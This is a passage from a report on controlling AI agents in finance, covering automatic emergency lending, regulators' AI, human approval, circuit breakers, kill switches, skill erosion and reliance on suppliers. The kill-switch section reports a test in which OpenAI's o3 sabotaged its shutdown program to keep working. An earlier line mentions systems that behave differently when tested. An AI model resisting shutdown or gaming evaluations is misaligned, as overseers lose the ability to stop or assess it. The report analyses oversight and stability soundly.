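|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | £6 billion |
| 2 | 4% | £8 billion |
| 3 | 4.33% | £8.7 billion |
| Final | 4.5% | £9 billion |

This system would produce in advance the kind of total that nobody had before the 1987 crash. A person could follow how the total was reached without understanding any of the AI systems involved. The Bank of England did something similar in a 2024 exercise in which financial firms could adjust their strategies as an imaginary crisis developed.

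The authority would still need honest answers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks to exaggerate how badly things will go without public help, as they already do in most crises. Officials could catch this by comparing several banks' answers and varying the questions. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test would be harder to catch.

Danielsson and Uthemann concede that their proposal would still be subject to the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law, because firms would adapt to the questions. The questions would also probably be based on past crises, so the links seem most useful for finding out how firms would respond to dangers officials have already thought of.

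### Lending before anyone can meet

In past crises, officials could telephone bankers and persuade them to hold back. In 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan brought New York's banks together to contain a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an AI agent might sell everything before its owner can answer a call from the head of the Federal Reserve.

One proposal is for central banks to make emergency loans automatically when market stress reaches a set level. A bank might hand over £100 million of bonds as security and receive £95 million within seconds. The £5 million difference, called a haircut, protects the central bank if the bonds lose value. Some large non-bank financial firms might also have access.

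The promise of a loan could prevent a run, so that the loan is never needed. Suppose the fund in the earlier example, with £30,000 in cash and £70,000 in bonds, could borrow 95% of the bonds' value instead of selling them quickly for 80%. It could then raise £96,500 at once, enough to pay all 100 investors £965 each. They would have much less to gain by leaving early.

But the fund might then hold less cash and take more risk. A known trigger also gives traders a reason to manipulate prices. If bond prices are close to the trigger and the emergency loan would save a bank £3 million, the bank could come out ahead even if it lost £1 million selling bonds to push prices past the trigger. Charging more for the loan reduces this temptation but also makes the loan less effective at stopping a run.

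Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a published trigger can discourage attacks, because traders know they can't profit from a deeper fall. Brunnermeier argues instead that predictability helps traders exploit the central bank. Both could be right in different cases. A published promise is safer when the bonds are sound and the only problem is a shortage of cash, but it lets firms pass their losses to the public when the bonds may be worth much less than their price.

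A system that lends automatically can distinguish these cases only if somebody has worked out how in advance. People with one weekend to decide often can't tell them apart either, so automating the decision loses less human judgement than it might seem to.

With a fixed trigger, people still control the policy, though not each loan, because they write the rule beforehand and anyone can read it. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a second kind of facility, in which the central bank's AI simulates possible responses to a crisis, chooses the best and carries it out, either by itself or with a person watching. Officials might then have to approve a rescue they did not understand, or explain it afterwards.

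Danielsson and Uthemann's other arguments cast doubt on this second idea. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis only about once in 43 years, and each is different, so an AI system has few useful examples to learn from. The best response may also be new, as when Sweden's authorities split a failing bank's good loans from its bad ones in 1992, or when Switzerland used emergency powers to resolve Credit Suisse in 2023. The AI would be least reliable when its decisions mattered most, which Danielsson and Uthemann call wrong-way risk.

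### AI agents at the regulator

Britain's FCA has said more than most authorities about how it would use AI agents. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator". In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), said that legislation "will never keep up" with technology and that the FCA might act before new laws arrive.

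The *Mills Review* recommended that the FCA use agents to check firms' submissions, ask for more information and look for patterns across the market. Problems caused by a change to a popular AI model might be too few for any one firm to notice, but obvious to a regulator watching hundreds of firms. Supervisors' agents could eventually exchange information directly with firms' agents.

The review would let the FCA's agents prepare actions for a person to approve, but not act continuously while people only monitor the results. The FCA is implementing six of the review's seven recommendations, according to The Paypers (2026). In August 2026 the regulator also gave firms' software direct access to its rulebook, and it is working on a similar system for collecting data. The review deals mainly with retail finance (Mondaq, *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*,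 2026), so it covers trading between large institutions in less detail.

One planned agent, the market first responder, would monitor wholesale markets, for which the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. If it flagged one row in ten million, supervisors would have 100 alerts a day, which they could investigate themselves and act on. But they would not see what the agent had missed unless they also examined a sample of the unflagged rows. Even an imperfect agent could improve supervision, because people could never read a billion rows a day themselves.

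Decisions that people can't easily check are more troubling. Danielsson and Uthemann ask who is accountable when a regulator's AI makes a decision, and how a firm could challenge it. The AI might be unable to explain its decision to the firm, the regulator or a judge. A bank that had to raise £500 million because of an AI system's risk score could struggle to find out why, much like a customer refused a loan.

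Requiring a person to approve an AI system's advice may not keep officials in control. They may stop questioning the system as they see it give good advice, and Danielsson and Uthemann warn that it can then become the real decision-maker. If it uses the same model as the banks, it may also miss the same risks they do. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities run several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data.

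Brunnermeier would ideally go further and bar the release of any AI model or AI-based financial product until the supervisor had a more capable model. The supervisor would probably have to get that model from one of the companies whose products it checks.

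## Can people stop AI systems in an emergency?

Supervision and emergency lending may come too late in a crash that lasts only minutes. Someone then has to stop the systems doing the damage. A bank can make an agent wait for a person's approval, an exchange can pause trading with a circuit breaker, and a firm or an authority can shut systems off with a kill switch. The financial industry already uses all of these controls, but it developed them mainly for human staff and programs that follow written rules.

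### Approving each action

Suppose an agent in a bank's payments department takes 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, so 48 people would have to spend seven hours a day on it. Checking 1% of them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which one person can manage.

Reviewing a random 1% sample of an agent's actions is a good way to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but it prevents very few of them. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a day and 50 are wrong, the reviewer has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. If a single action would be disastrous, the reviewer has a 1% chance of seeing it.

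The bank could instead require a person's approval for only the largest actions. Brunnermeier points out that this threshold is hard to set. If it is too high, the agent acts unchecked when a check matters most, and if it is too low, reviewers get so many requests that they start to approve everything.

A size threshold also misses harm that builds up from many small actions. Knight Capital's faulty program made about 4 million trades in 2012, averaging roughly 100 shares each. A rule that sent large orders to a person would have let almost all of these trades through, but a limit on the firm's total position could have stopped them.

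Two minutes is also far too long for a market maker that resets its prices many times a second. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Sintra in June 2026, Breeden said that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

### Approval without checking

People often accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events. Others had an aid that was usually reliable, and when it failed to alert them to an event, they responded correctly only 59% of the time. When it recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed the mistake.

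Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experienced people still miss many of them. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group classified 80% and 20% correctly.

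Bank staff have also approved things they did not check. In 2010 it emerged that employees of US mortgage companies had been swearing to the accuracy of foreclosure documents without reading them. One of them, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left roughly a minute for each.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's software produced 711 warnings, showed the first 18 lines of them in a pop-up window, and let the trader dismiss them all without scrolling down. The warnings relied on the trader to act and stopped none of the order, but separate limits that no trader could override automatically blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the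 order. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

A bank could at least measure how carefully its reviewers work by planting faulty payments for them to catch. Airport security software sometimes tests staff this way, by adding images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. If reviewers reject only 8 of 20 planted errors, the bank should assume that they catch about 40% of similar real ones, and set the agent's limits accordingly.

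Even a careful reviewer can only judge an action they understand. Suppose an agent asks to sell £40 million of bonds and buy a complicated set of derivatives. The reviewer can confirm that the amounts are within the limits, but may not know whether the trade is sensible. Brunnermeier argues that a person who approves such an action does so blindly. If the trade goes wrong, the bank can blame the reviewer, but requiring approval gave it no more control over the agent.

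His argument is weaker for simple actions. A clerk can compare a payment with an invoice without knowing anything about the agent that prepared it. Fear of blame can also restore some control, because it may lead a reviewer to refuse any trade that nobody can explain. The bank would then lose some good trades along with the bad ones, and its managers might press the reviewer to approve such trades anyway.

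### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker stops trading without relying on anyone's judgement at the time. US exchanges halt trading in all shares if the S&P 500 share index falls too far below its level at the end of the previous day. The table shows the thresholds when that level is 6,000.

| Fall in the index | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
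| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. The 20% threshold applies all day.

Each company's shares also have their own price limits, which move with the price. For most large companies, no one can trade a share at more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, trades must take place between $38 and $42. If the best offers to buy or sell stay at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes. These limits would have prevented Accenture's shares from dropping to one cent in the Flash Crash.

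Pausing trading in individual shares can disrupt other parts of the market. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. Without reliable prices for the shares in a fund, market makers could not work out what the fund was worth, so they offered less for it or stopped trading it. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

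The market-wide thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the 13% threshold. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened.

A group of exchanges and trading firms studied the four halts and reported in 2021 that they had worked as intended and helped calm trading. The group's members had helped design the rules, so they were not neutral judges. The index still closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0% on the first three days, and 5.2% on the fourth. But the pandemic gave investors good reason to sell, and circuit breakers are meant to keep trading orderly rather than to hold prices up.

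China had a much worse experience. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell by 5% that afternoon, and the fall reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds again, and the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

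### The rush to sell before a halt

China's regulator blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers it.

Suppose a fund has to sell £10 million of shares today to repay a lender. Selling at once would bring in £100,000 less than it expects to get later in the day, but if a trading halt keeps it from selling today, missing the payment will cost it £1 million. With a 5% chance of a halt, waiting has an expected cost of £50,000, so the fund waits. If prices fall and the chance rises to 20%, the expected cost is £200,000, so it sells. Its sale pushes prices closer to the level that triggers a halt, which gives the next fund more reason to sell.

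The fund would have no such reason to hurry if the halt lasted only 15 minutes, because it could still sell before the end of the day. In China the threshold for closing the market was just two percentage points beyond the one for the first halt, so a trader who waited risked being unable to sell until the next morning. In the United States the gap is 13 points.

Economic theory supports the magnet effect more clearly than the data do. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues modelled a market in which a circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the threshold and increases the chance of reaching it. Studies of real markets have had mixed results. In 2003, David Cho and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of a similar effect near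 the lower one. In 2007, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where shares that reached a limit went into a short auction and traders did not have to wait long. The US group that studied March 2020 found no significant magnet effect either.

The rule's design therefore seems to matter a good deal. But a falling currency and fears that large shareholders were about to sell were also putting pressure on China's market, so some of the second fall on each day might have happened without the rule.

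Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could exploit trading halts. They could strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to trap a rival that needs to sell, or prepare to profit from the auction that reopens the market. He offers no evidence that this has happened. Moving the whole S&P 500 would be expensive, but triggering a pause in one thinly traded share might cost very little.

A pause is still useful when nobody understands the AI systems involved. People can find out whether there is any news, raise cash and decide whether shares now look cheap. Brunnermeier says circuit breakers have also helped in flash crashes by giving slower investors time to buy. However, 15 minutes may not be enough to find out why a group of AI agents was selling, since investigators of earlier crashes needed months. The exchange would then have to reopen without knowing whether the agents would start selling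 again.

Circuit breakers also cover only part of the financial system. Banks and funds trade many bonds and currencies directly with one another, so no exchange can halt trading for everyone. Bank deposits have no standard equivalent either. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week to stop a nationwide run. The run ended, but during the closure people could not withdraw their money, and some employers paid wages in their own vouchers.

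### Switching off one firm

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange. Exchanges must have their own kill switch too. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU.

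US rules are less specific. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to use automatic controls that block orders that exceed set limits or look like mistakes, but it does not explicitly require a kill switch. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring one for algorithmic trading in futures, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020. Many US exchanges offer brokers a kill switch anyway.

Kill switches let a firm stop a program before it knows what has gone wrong. Knight Capital's staff tried to find the fault first. The firm lost an average of more than $10 million a minute while its program ran, so stopping it in the first five minutes would probably have saved the company. But a kill switch cannot undo trades, so Knight would still have had to sell the unwanted shares it had bought.

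The switch also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown program so that it could keep working. o3 is now an old model and the test didn't involve managing money, but a bank would still be unwise to rely on an instruction such as "stop when told". The broker or the exchange can block an agent's orders whatever the agent does, as long as the agent can't get into their systems.

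### Switching off a whole market

In her Sintra speech, Breeden said that the Bank of England could use its work with simulated markets to explore whether authorities need something like market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* presented the speech as a sign that the Bank might change its approach, after years of insisting that existing rules were enough.

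Breeden only raised the question, and her speech contains no design for such a switch. Three months later, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that formal regulation may come in time, but that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come first, according to the Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

Designers would have to decide which orders to block. EU exchanges already know which orders come from algorithms, but some of those algorithms are simple programs that have run safely for years. Designers would also have to decide whether a hand-written program that uses a forecast from a learned model counts as AI. The authority would also need the cooperation of other countries, because a fund whose agent can't trade in London may be able to trade similar contracts in Chicago.

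The more basic objection is that the switch could make a crash worse. Brunnermeier points out that algorithms do most of the market making, so shutting them off would remove much of the market's liquidity. Suppose buyers normally want £10 million of a share for every 1% its price falls, and algorithms place £8 million of those orders. A £5 million sale would lower the price by 0.5% with the algorithms on and by 2.5% with them off.

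A sudden stop can also leave firms only partly protected. Suppose a market maker has bought £50 million of shares from its customers and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall in prices. When the switch cuts it off, it has sold only £20 million of futures. If prices then fall by 4%, it loses £2 million on the shares and gains £0.8 million on the futures, for a net loss of £1.2 million instead of the roughly zero it had planned. Its lenders may ask for a larger deposit, which could force it to sell the shares into a falling market. Brunnermeier expects many such demands for cash to arrive at the same time.

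In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) argues that firms can't simply turn off AI systems they need in order to function, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Brunnermeier thinks that a kill switch could become unusable in practice if society came to depend on AI trading, because human traders could not replace the lost liquidity.

These objections are strong if the switch stops AI systems while everyone else keeps trading. They are weaker if the exchange halts all trading first, because nobody can then sell into a market without buyers, though firms may still lose money on contracts that trade elsewhere. They are also weaker if market makers have already left before anyone uses the switch. In the Flash Crash, buy orders for the main futures contract almost disappeared even though every program was free to trade. Shutting off the remaining programs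 then would have removed very few buy orders.

### Matching the brake to the failure

| What goes wrong | Most suitable brake | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| An agent proposes one large, unusual loan or payment | Approval by a person who can check it | Minutes to days |
| One firm's system sends out faulty orders | Fixed limits, then the firm's own kill switch | Less than a second for the limits, seconds to minutes for the switch |
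| One share's price jumps or collapses | Limits on that share's price | At once for the limits, 15 seconds before a pause |
| The whole share market plunges | Market-wide circuit breaker | Almost at once after the index reaches the threshold |
| Customers' agents empty a bank | Delays on large transfers | At once, if the bank has set them up beforehand |
| A model that many firms use goes wrong | A market halt, then a gradual shutdown of the affected agents | Unknown, because nobody has tried it |

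Automatic controls act fastest, and people have to set their limits before anything goes wrong. A kill switch is slower because somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to act. That person may hesitate, since stopping a healthy system could cost the firm millions and the benefit of stopping a faulty one early is hard to prove. Human approval is the slowest control and suits decisions that can wait.

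The hardest case is when many firms use the same faulty model, because a kill switch that is safe to use on one market maker could remove most of them at once. The exchange could halt trading, then let the affected agents back only to make trades that reduce their risk, such as completing a half-finished hedge. Other traders would need to supply enough liquidity in the meantime. Brunnermeier thinks a separate market for people would make a kill switch more credible, because essential trading could move there while the AI systems were off.

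## Could people take the work back later?

A kill switch stops an AI system for minutes or hours. If a bank wants to stop using the system permanently, or its supplier stops providing it, somebody else has to take over the work immediately. After a few years of relying on the system, the bank's staff may have forgotten how to do that work, the bank may have scrapped the software they used before, and only a few outside companies may be able to supply a replacement.

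### An accounting program that nobody understood

The closest case in finance involved ordinary software rather than AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees that sold IT and accounting services. For about a decade, its accountants used a program to calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in the recorded value of things such as machinery. Finnish firms can report different depreciation in their accounts and their tax returns. The program kept the two consistent and filled in the tax forms.

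In 2015 managers replaced the old program with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the staff. The accountants could not fully explain which features they needed, because they did not know everything the old program had done. The managers left out the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, which they considered a "luxury feature", and nobody made those allocations for two years. The accountants found out when the numbers in the balance sheet did not match.

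The accountants did recover. They studied the tax rules, took courses, wrote manuals and worked out the old program's logic from its past results. For the hardest cases, they paid the program's maker for advice. This worked partly because they could still open the old program and its maker was still in business. One accountant had never done the work by hand, so she had to learn it for the first time.

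The study rests on 18 interviews, and only three interviewees had used both systems. Nobody had measured the accountants' skills before or after. In a later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) argue that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills have been lost. They have little reason to check when a program works reliably.

### Measurements from hospitals and cockpits

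Researchers have measured skill loss more directly in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the doctors' clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

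The decline may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published criticisms of the study: the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, it did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and two related measures did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Because the trial was small, its margin of error allows for a true fall to about 23%, so it does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

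In both countries, the doctors still did every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. A treasurer whose agent arranges the bank's loans gets much less practice than those doctors did.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because the autopilot does most of the flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to fly by hand had held up fairly well, even with little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Managing a bank's cash is almost entirely mental work. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and a bank could likewise let its treasury staff manage cash without the AI more often.

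People who start their careers with AI may never learn the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the work less well, were worse at finding errors, and did not finish significantly faster.

Managers can also learn little from good results with AI about how their staff would cope without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The participants chose whether to use AI, so the weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. But the AI users' scores with help overstated how well they did alone afterwards.

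### How long the way back stays open

Suppose ten people at a bank can manage its cash by hand, and the bank would need six of them to take the work back from an AI agent. Once the agent takes over, the bank stops training replacements, and each year 15% of the remaining experts leave or fall out of practice. About six are left after three years and about five after four. From then on, the bank can't take the work back immediately, even though the agent hasn't changed.

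A single bank that had delegated work to AI could hire experts from its rivals to take the work back, but there would be few to hire if all the banks had delegated at about the same time.

Old software disappears in a similar way. Engineers have to update an unused program whenever payment formats or regulations change, and in an ordinary year the bank gets no benefit from the expense. Brunnermeier compares this with satellite navigation, which has made paper maps harder to buy and people worse at finding their way without it. People who depend on a technology can lose the knowledge they would need to stop using it.

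### What happened when the power failed in Spain

Central banks already maintain cash as a fallback for one automated part of finance, electronic payments. The value of cash became clear on 28 April 2025, when the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33. Some areas had no electricity for about 22 hours.

*The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compares payments in Spain on the day of the blackout with those three weeks earlier. Card payments fell by about 55%, and payments through Bizum, a phone-based service, by about 75%. Some card payments still went through, so Brunnermeier's claim that they failed and only cash cleared is too strong. Many large shops had generators, and some could approve chip cards without a network connection. Card sales at large distributors and food companies fell by 35%, compared with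 69% in general retail. The systems banks use to pay one another ran normally.

Cash was also hard to get. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power, and withdrawals fell by 34%. Banknotes therefore mostly helped people who already had some. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025) cites a survey in which 39% of Spaniards kept cash at home as a precaution. Withdrawals were more than double their usual level in the two days after the power cut. In Spain's islands, where the power stayed on, they also jumped on the day of the cut.

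Faella and Zamora-Pérez, of the European Central Bank, call cash a "spare tire" for the payment system. Demand for cash surges in rare emergencies, so a central bank that stocked only enough for ordinary weeks would run out when people needed it most. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest that households keep roughly €70 to €100 per person, or enough for about three days.

Sweden has had to rebuild part of its cash fallback by law. The Riksbank, its central bank, used to have a single banknote depot and must now have at least five, according to its *Payments Report 2025* (2025). It had three by March 2025 and planned to open the other two by January 2026. Companies must also warn the Riksbank before they stop providing services that affect access to cash. The Riksbank has been working on digital fallbacks too, and its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) describes a plan to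 make offline payments possible by the middle of that year.

Norway's central bank goes further in *Financial infrastructure 2026* (Norges Bank, 2026), where its board calls for a broad review of the outside companies and systems that critical financial functions depend on. The review could help the authorities decide whether to build independent backups for other parts of finance.

### Spare tyres for banks

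A bank that delegates trading, lending or cash management would need something similar for each. How much it needs depends on how long the work can be delayed.

| Job | When a stoppage starts to hurt | What the bank could keep ready |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Minutes to hours, if the bank holds risky positions | A simple, readable program for closing positions, and traders who have used it |
| Cash management | The same day, when payments fall due | A current list of payments due, bonds already lodged with the central bank as security for a loan, and staff who regularly borrow without the agent |
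| Lending | Days to weeks | A short scorecard, and credit officers who still decide some applications |

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day and a credit officer can decide 20. Replacing the AI with people alone would take 100 officers. If a simple scorecard could settle the clearest 80% of cases, 20 officers could handle the other 400. Those officers would have to decide some real applications every week while the AI was in use to stay in practice, which would cost more than leaving everything to the AI. The scorecard would probably misjudge more borrowers than the AI did, though a bank could accept that for a few weeks.

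A manual fallback is harder to maintain for trading than for payments. A shopkeeper needs no special skill to accept a €20 note, but a trader who wants to sell £50 million of bonds by telephone needs someone at another firm who can judge the price and has the money to buy. One firm's ability to trade manually is therefore of little use unless other firms have kept theirs.

### Changing suppliers

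A bank that loses access to one AI model might be able to switch to another instead of having people take over the work. Brunnermeier agrees that if many companies compete to supply AI, customers can move when one supplier has problems. If only a few do, each becomes a choke point, and its faults and price rises affect all its customers at once. British firms already buy much of their AI from a few suppliers. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted the online services of several British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax.

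There are good reasons to think switching between AI models will be easy. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and a programmer can often redirect a bank's requests from one to another in a few hours. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't change it or take it away. Brunnermeier notes that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in mid-2026, came close to the best Western models at a fraction of the cost.

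An open-weight model would make a good backup. The bank could test one version thoroughly and keep it for years without worrying about a supplier's short-notice updates. It would still need powerful computers to run the model, and renting them from a cloud company would replace one outside supplier with another. Some banks might also be unwilling to rely on a Chinese model, or their governments might forbid it.

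Two models can also react differently to the same instructions. For example, a bank's cash agent may rely on its current model to ask for approval when a payment looks odd, and a replacement model may not do so. The bank would have to test the agent with the new model before trusting it with large sums.

Switching models also doesn't restore lost skills. A bank that can choose among ten models doesn't depend on any one supplier, but if its staff can't tell whether a borrowing plan is sensible, they are no better at judging the new model's plans than the old one's.

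### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts most of the burden on financial firms. A bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers and, before signing a contract for an important service, consider whether it would depend too heavily on one of them. For critical or important functions, it must also have a tested plan for moving the service to another supplier or bringing it in-house. These duties normally cover an AI model that a bank uses over the internet.

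European authorities also directly oversee the suppliers that they designate as critical. They can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier does not provide the information or cooperate with an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The cloud companies resell some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the authorities can examine part of that service, but this gives them little say over how the two developers train and change the models.

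Britain's regime for critical third parties also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then test its resilience, manage changes to its services, report serious incidents and prepare for an orderly handover if a service ends. These duties could suit AI models, but they apply only to designated suppliers. In January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not designated anyone in the regime's first year. In July 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation. Meanwhile, British banks must make their own plans for leaving important suppliers.

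A bank's exit plan can work in a test and still fail when many banks use theirs at once. Suppose supplier A handles 50% of the banks' requests, B handles 30% and C handles 20%. If A withdraws its model and B and C can each handle a fifth more than usual, together they can take 60% of the requests, leaving 40% unanswered. Members of the AI Consortium have raised a similar concern, that a shortage of computing capacity and expertise could limit how firms respond when a widely used AI service fails.

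### Testing for a missing model

Brunnermeier proposes that central banks test for this by adding a scenario to their existing stress tests, which check whether banks would survive an imaginary recession or market crash. In the new scenario, a widely used AI model would fail, fall under an attacker's control or suddenly become unavailable. The central bank would check whether banks and payment systems could move to a rival model, go back to an earlier version and keep their critical work going. Many countries use the same few models, so their central banks would have to coordinate the tests.

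Such a test would have to allow for the time checking takes. If a person takes two minutes to check each payment, even a 3,000-payment test like the one described earlier would take 100 hours, or a full day for 14 people. A bank that had tested a second model in advance could switch to it much sooner, but would have to repeat the test whenever that model changed.

Going back to an earlier version may not help if an attacker has found a weakness both versions share. AI Consortium members noted that failures could spread between firms even where their models differ, because the systems can share other weak points. The scenario should therefore include a day when no suitable AI model is available. The exercise would also be more convincing if banks had to actually switch their systems, perhaps on a quiet afternoon, rather than only describe on paper how they would do it.

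### A dip or a tipping point

Brunnermeier sketches a graph of what could happen to society as a whole. AI's understanding rises quickly and then levels off, while society's understanding dips at first and then recovers.

The wider the gap between the curves, the less control people have, because supervisors can't properly vet a system they don't understand. If AI advances slowly enough, societal understanding dips only slightly and then recovers, but if AI advances too fast, it may fall below a tipping point. Supervisors would then understand too little to write effective rules, poorly regulated AI would do more damage to trust and understanding, and the next rules would be worse still.

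A bank's treasury department could have its own tipping point. If four of its staff can still manage cash by hand, they can teach four more. Once the last of them has left, the bank has to find teachers elsewhere, and if no other bank has any, people would have to work out the job again from old records.

Brunnermeier has no data behind the curves in his graph, and nobody can say how deep the dip would be or where the tipping point lies. Parts of his argument are very speculative, such as his suggestion that in the extreme case people might return to mystical thinking. Those who argue that people could gradually and irreversibly lose their influence to AI also can't say at what point the loss would become permanent.

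People have also recovered skills they had given up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought the lessons back in 2015 because of the risk of attacks on satellite navigation. It could draw on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. In finance, small banks that are slow to adopt AI agents might preserve some skills in the same way, although their staff would have no experience of managing a very large bank's cash.

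## Which rules and market designs could keep finance understandable?

Keeping staff who can do an AI agent's work costs a bank money every year, and a rival without that expense can offer cheaper loans. Authorities can remove that advantage by imposing the same duties on all banks. They can also redesign markets so that people can still trade when they don't understand the AI systems around them. Many of the duties already exist in some form, but most of the market designs are only proposals.

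### Twelve practices

The broadest list of duties comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out 12 practices for financial firms of every kind.

| Practices | What the firm should do |
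|---|---|
| 1–4 | Have its board set a strategy for AI, make named people accountable, manage AI risks in a documented way, and keep its staff's knowledge up to date |
| 5–7 | Judge how important and risky each use of AI is, choose a suitable model, and keep its data accurate and secure |
| 8–10 | Know how far people can explain each model, test and monitor its performance, and have people oversee it |
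| 11–12 | Prepare for cyber attacks and manage its reliance on outside suppliers |

Under practice 8, a firm that can't explain a model should compensate with tighter limits, more testing or closer human checks. If the remaining risk is still too high, it should consider a simpler model, or no AI at all, even if the alternative performs worse. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing program, and postponed using it. A bank would find it harder to give up an opaque model that earned more than its existing program.

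In Practice 10, on human oversight, the FSB suggests that when agents handle customers' money, one or two people approve any transaction above a certain value. A firm can also keep the agent out of the payment system and have a person enter its instructions. The firm should check its reviewers too, since a reviewer who approves everything may not be reading the requests, and constant overruling may be a sign that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

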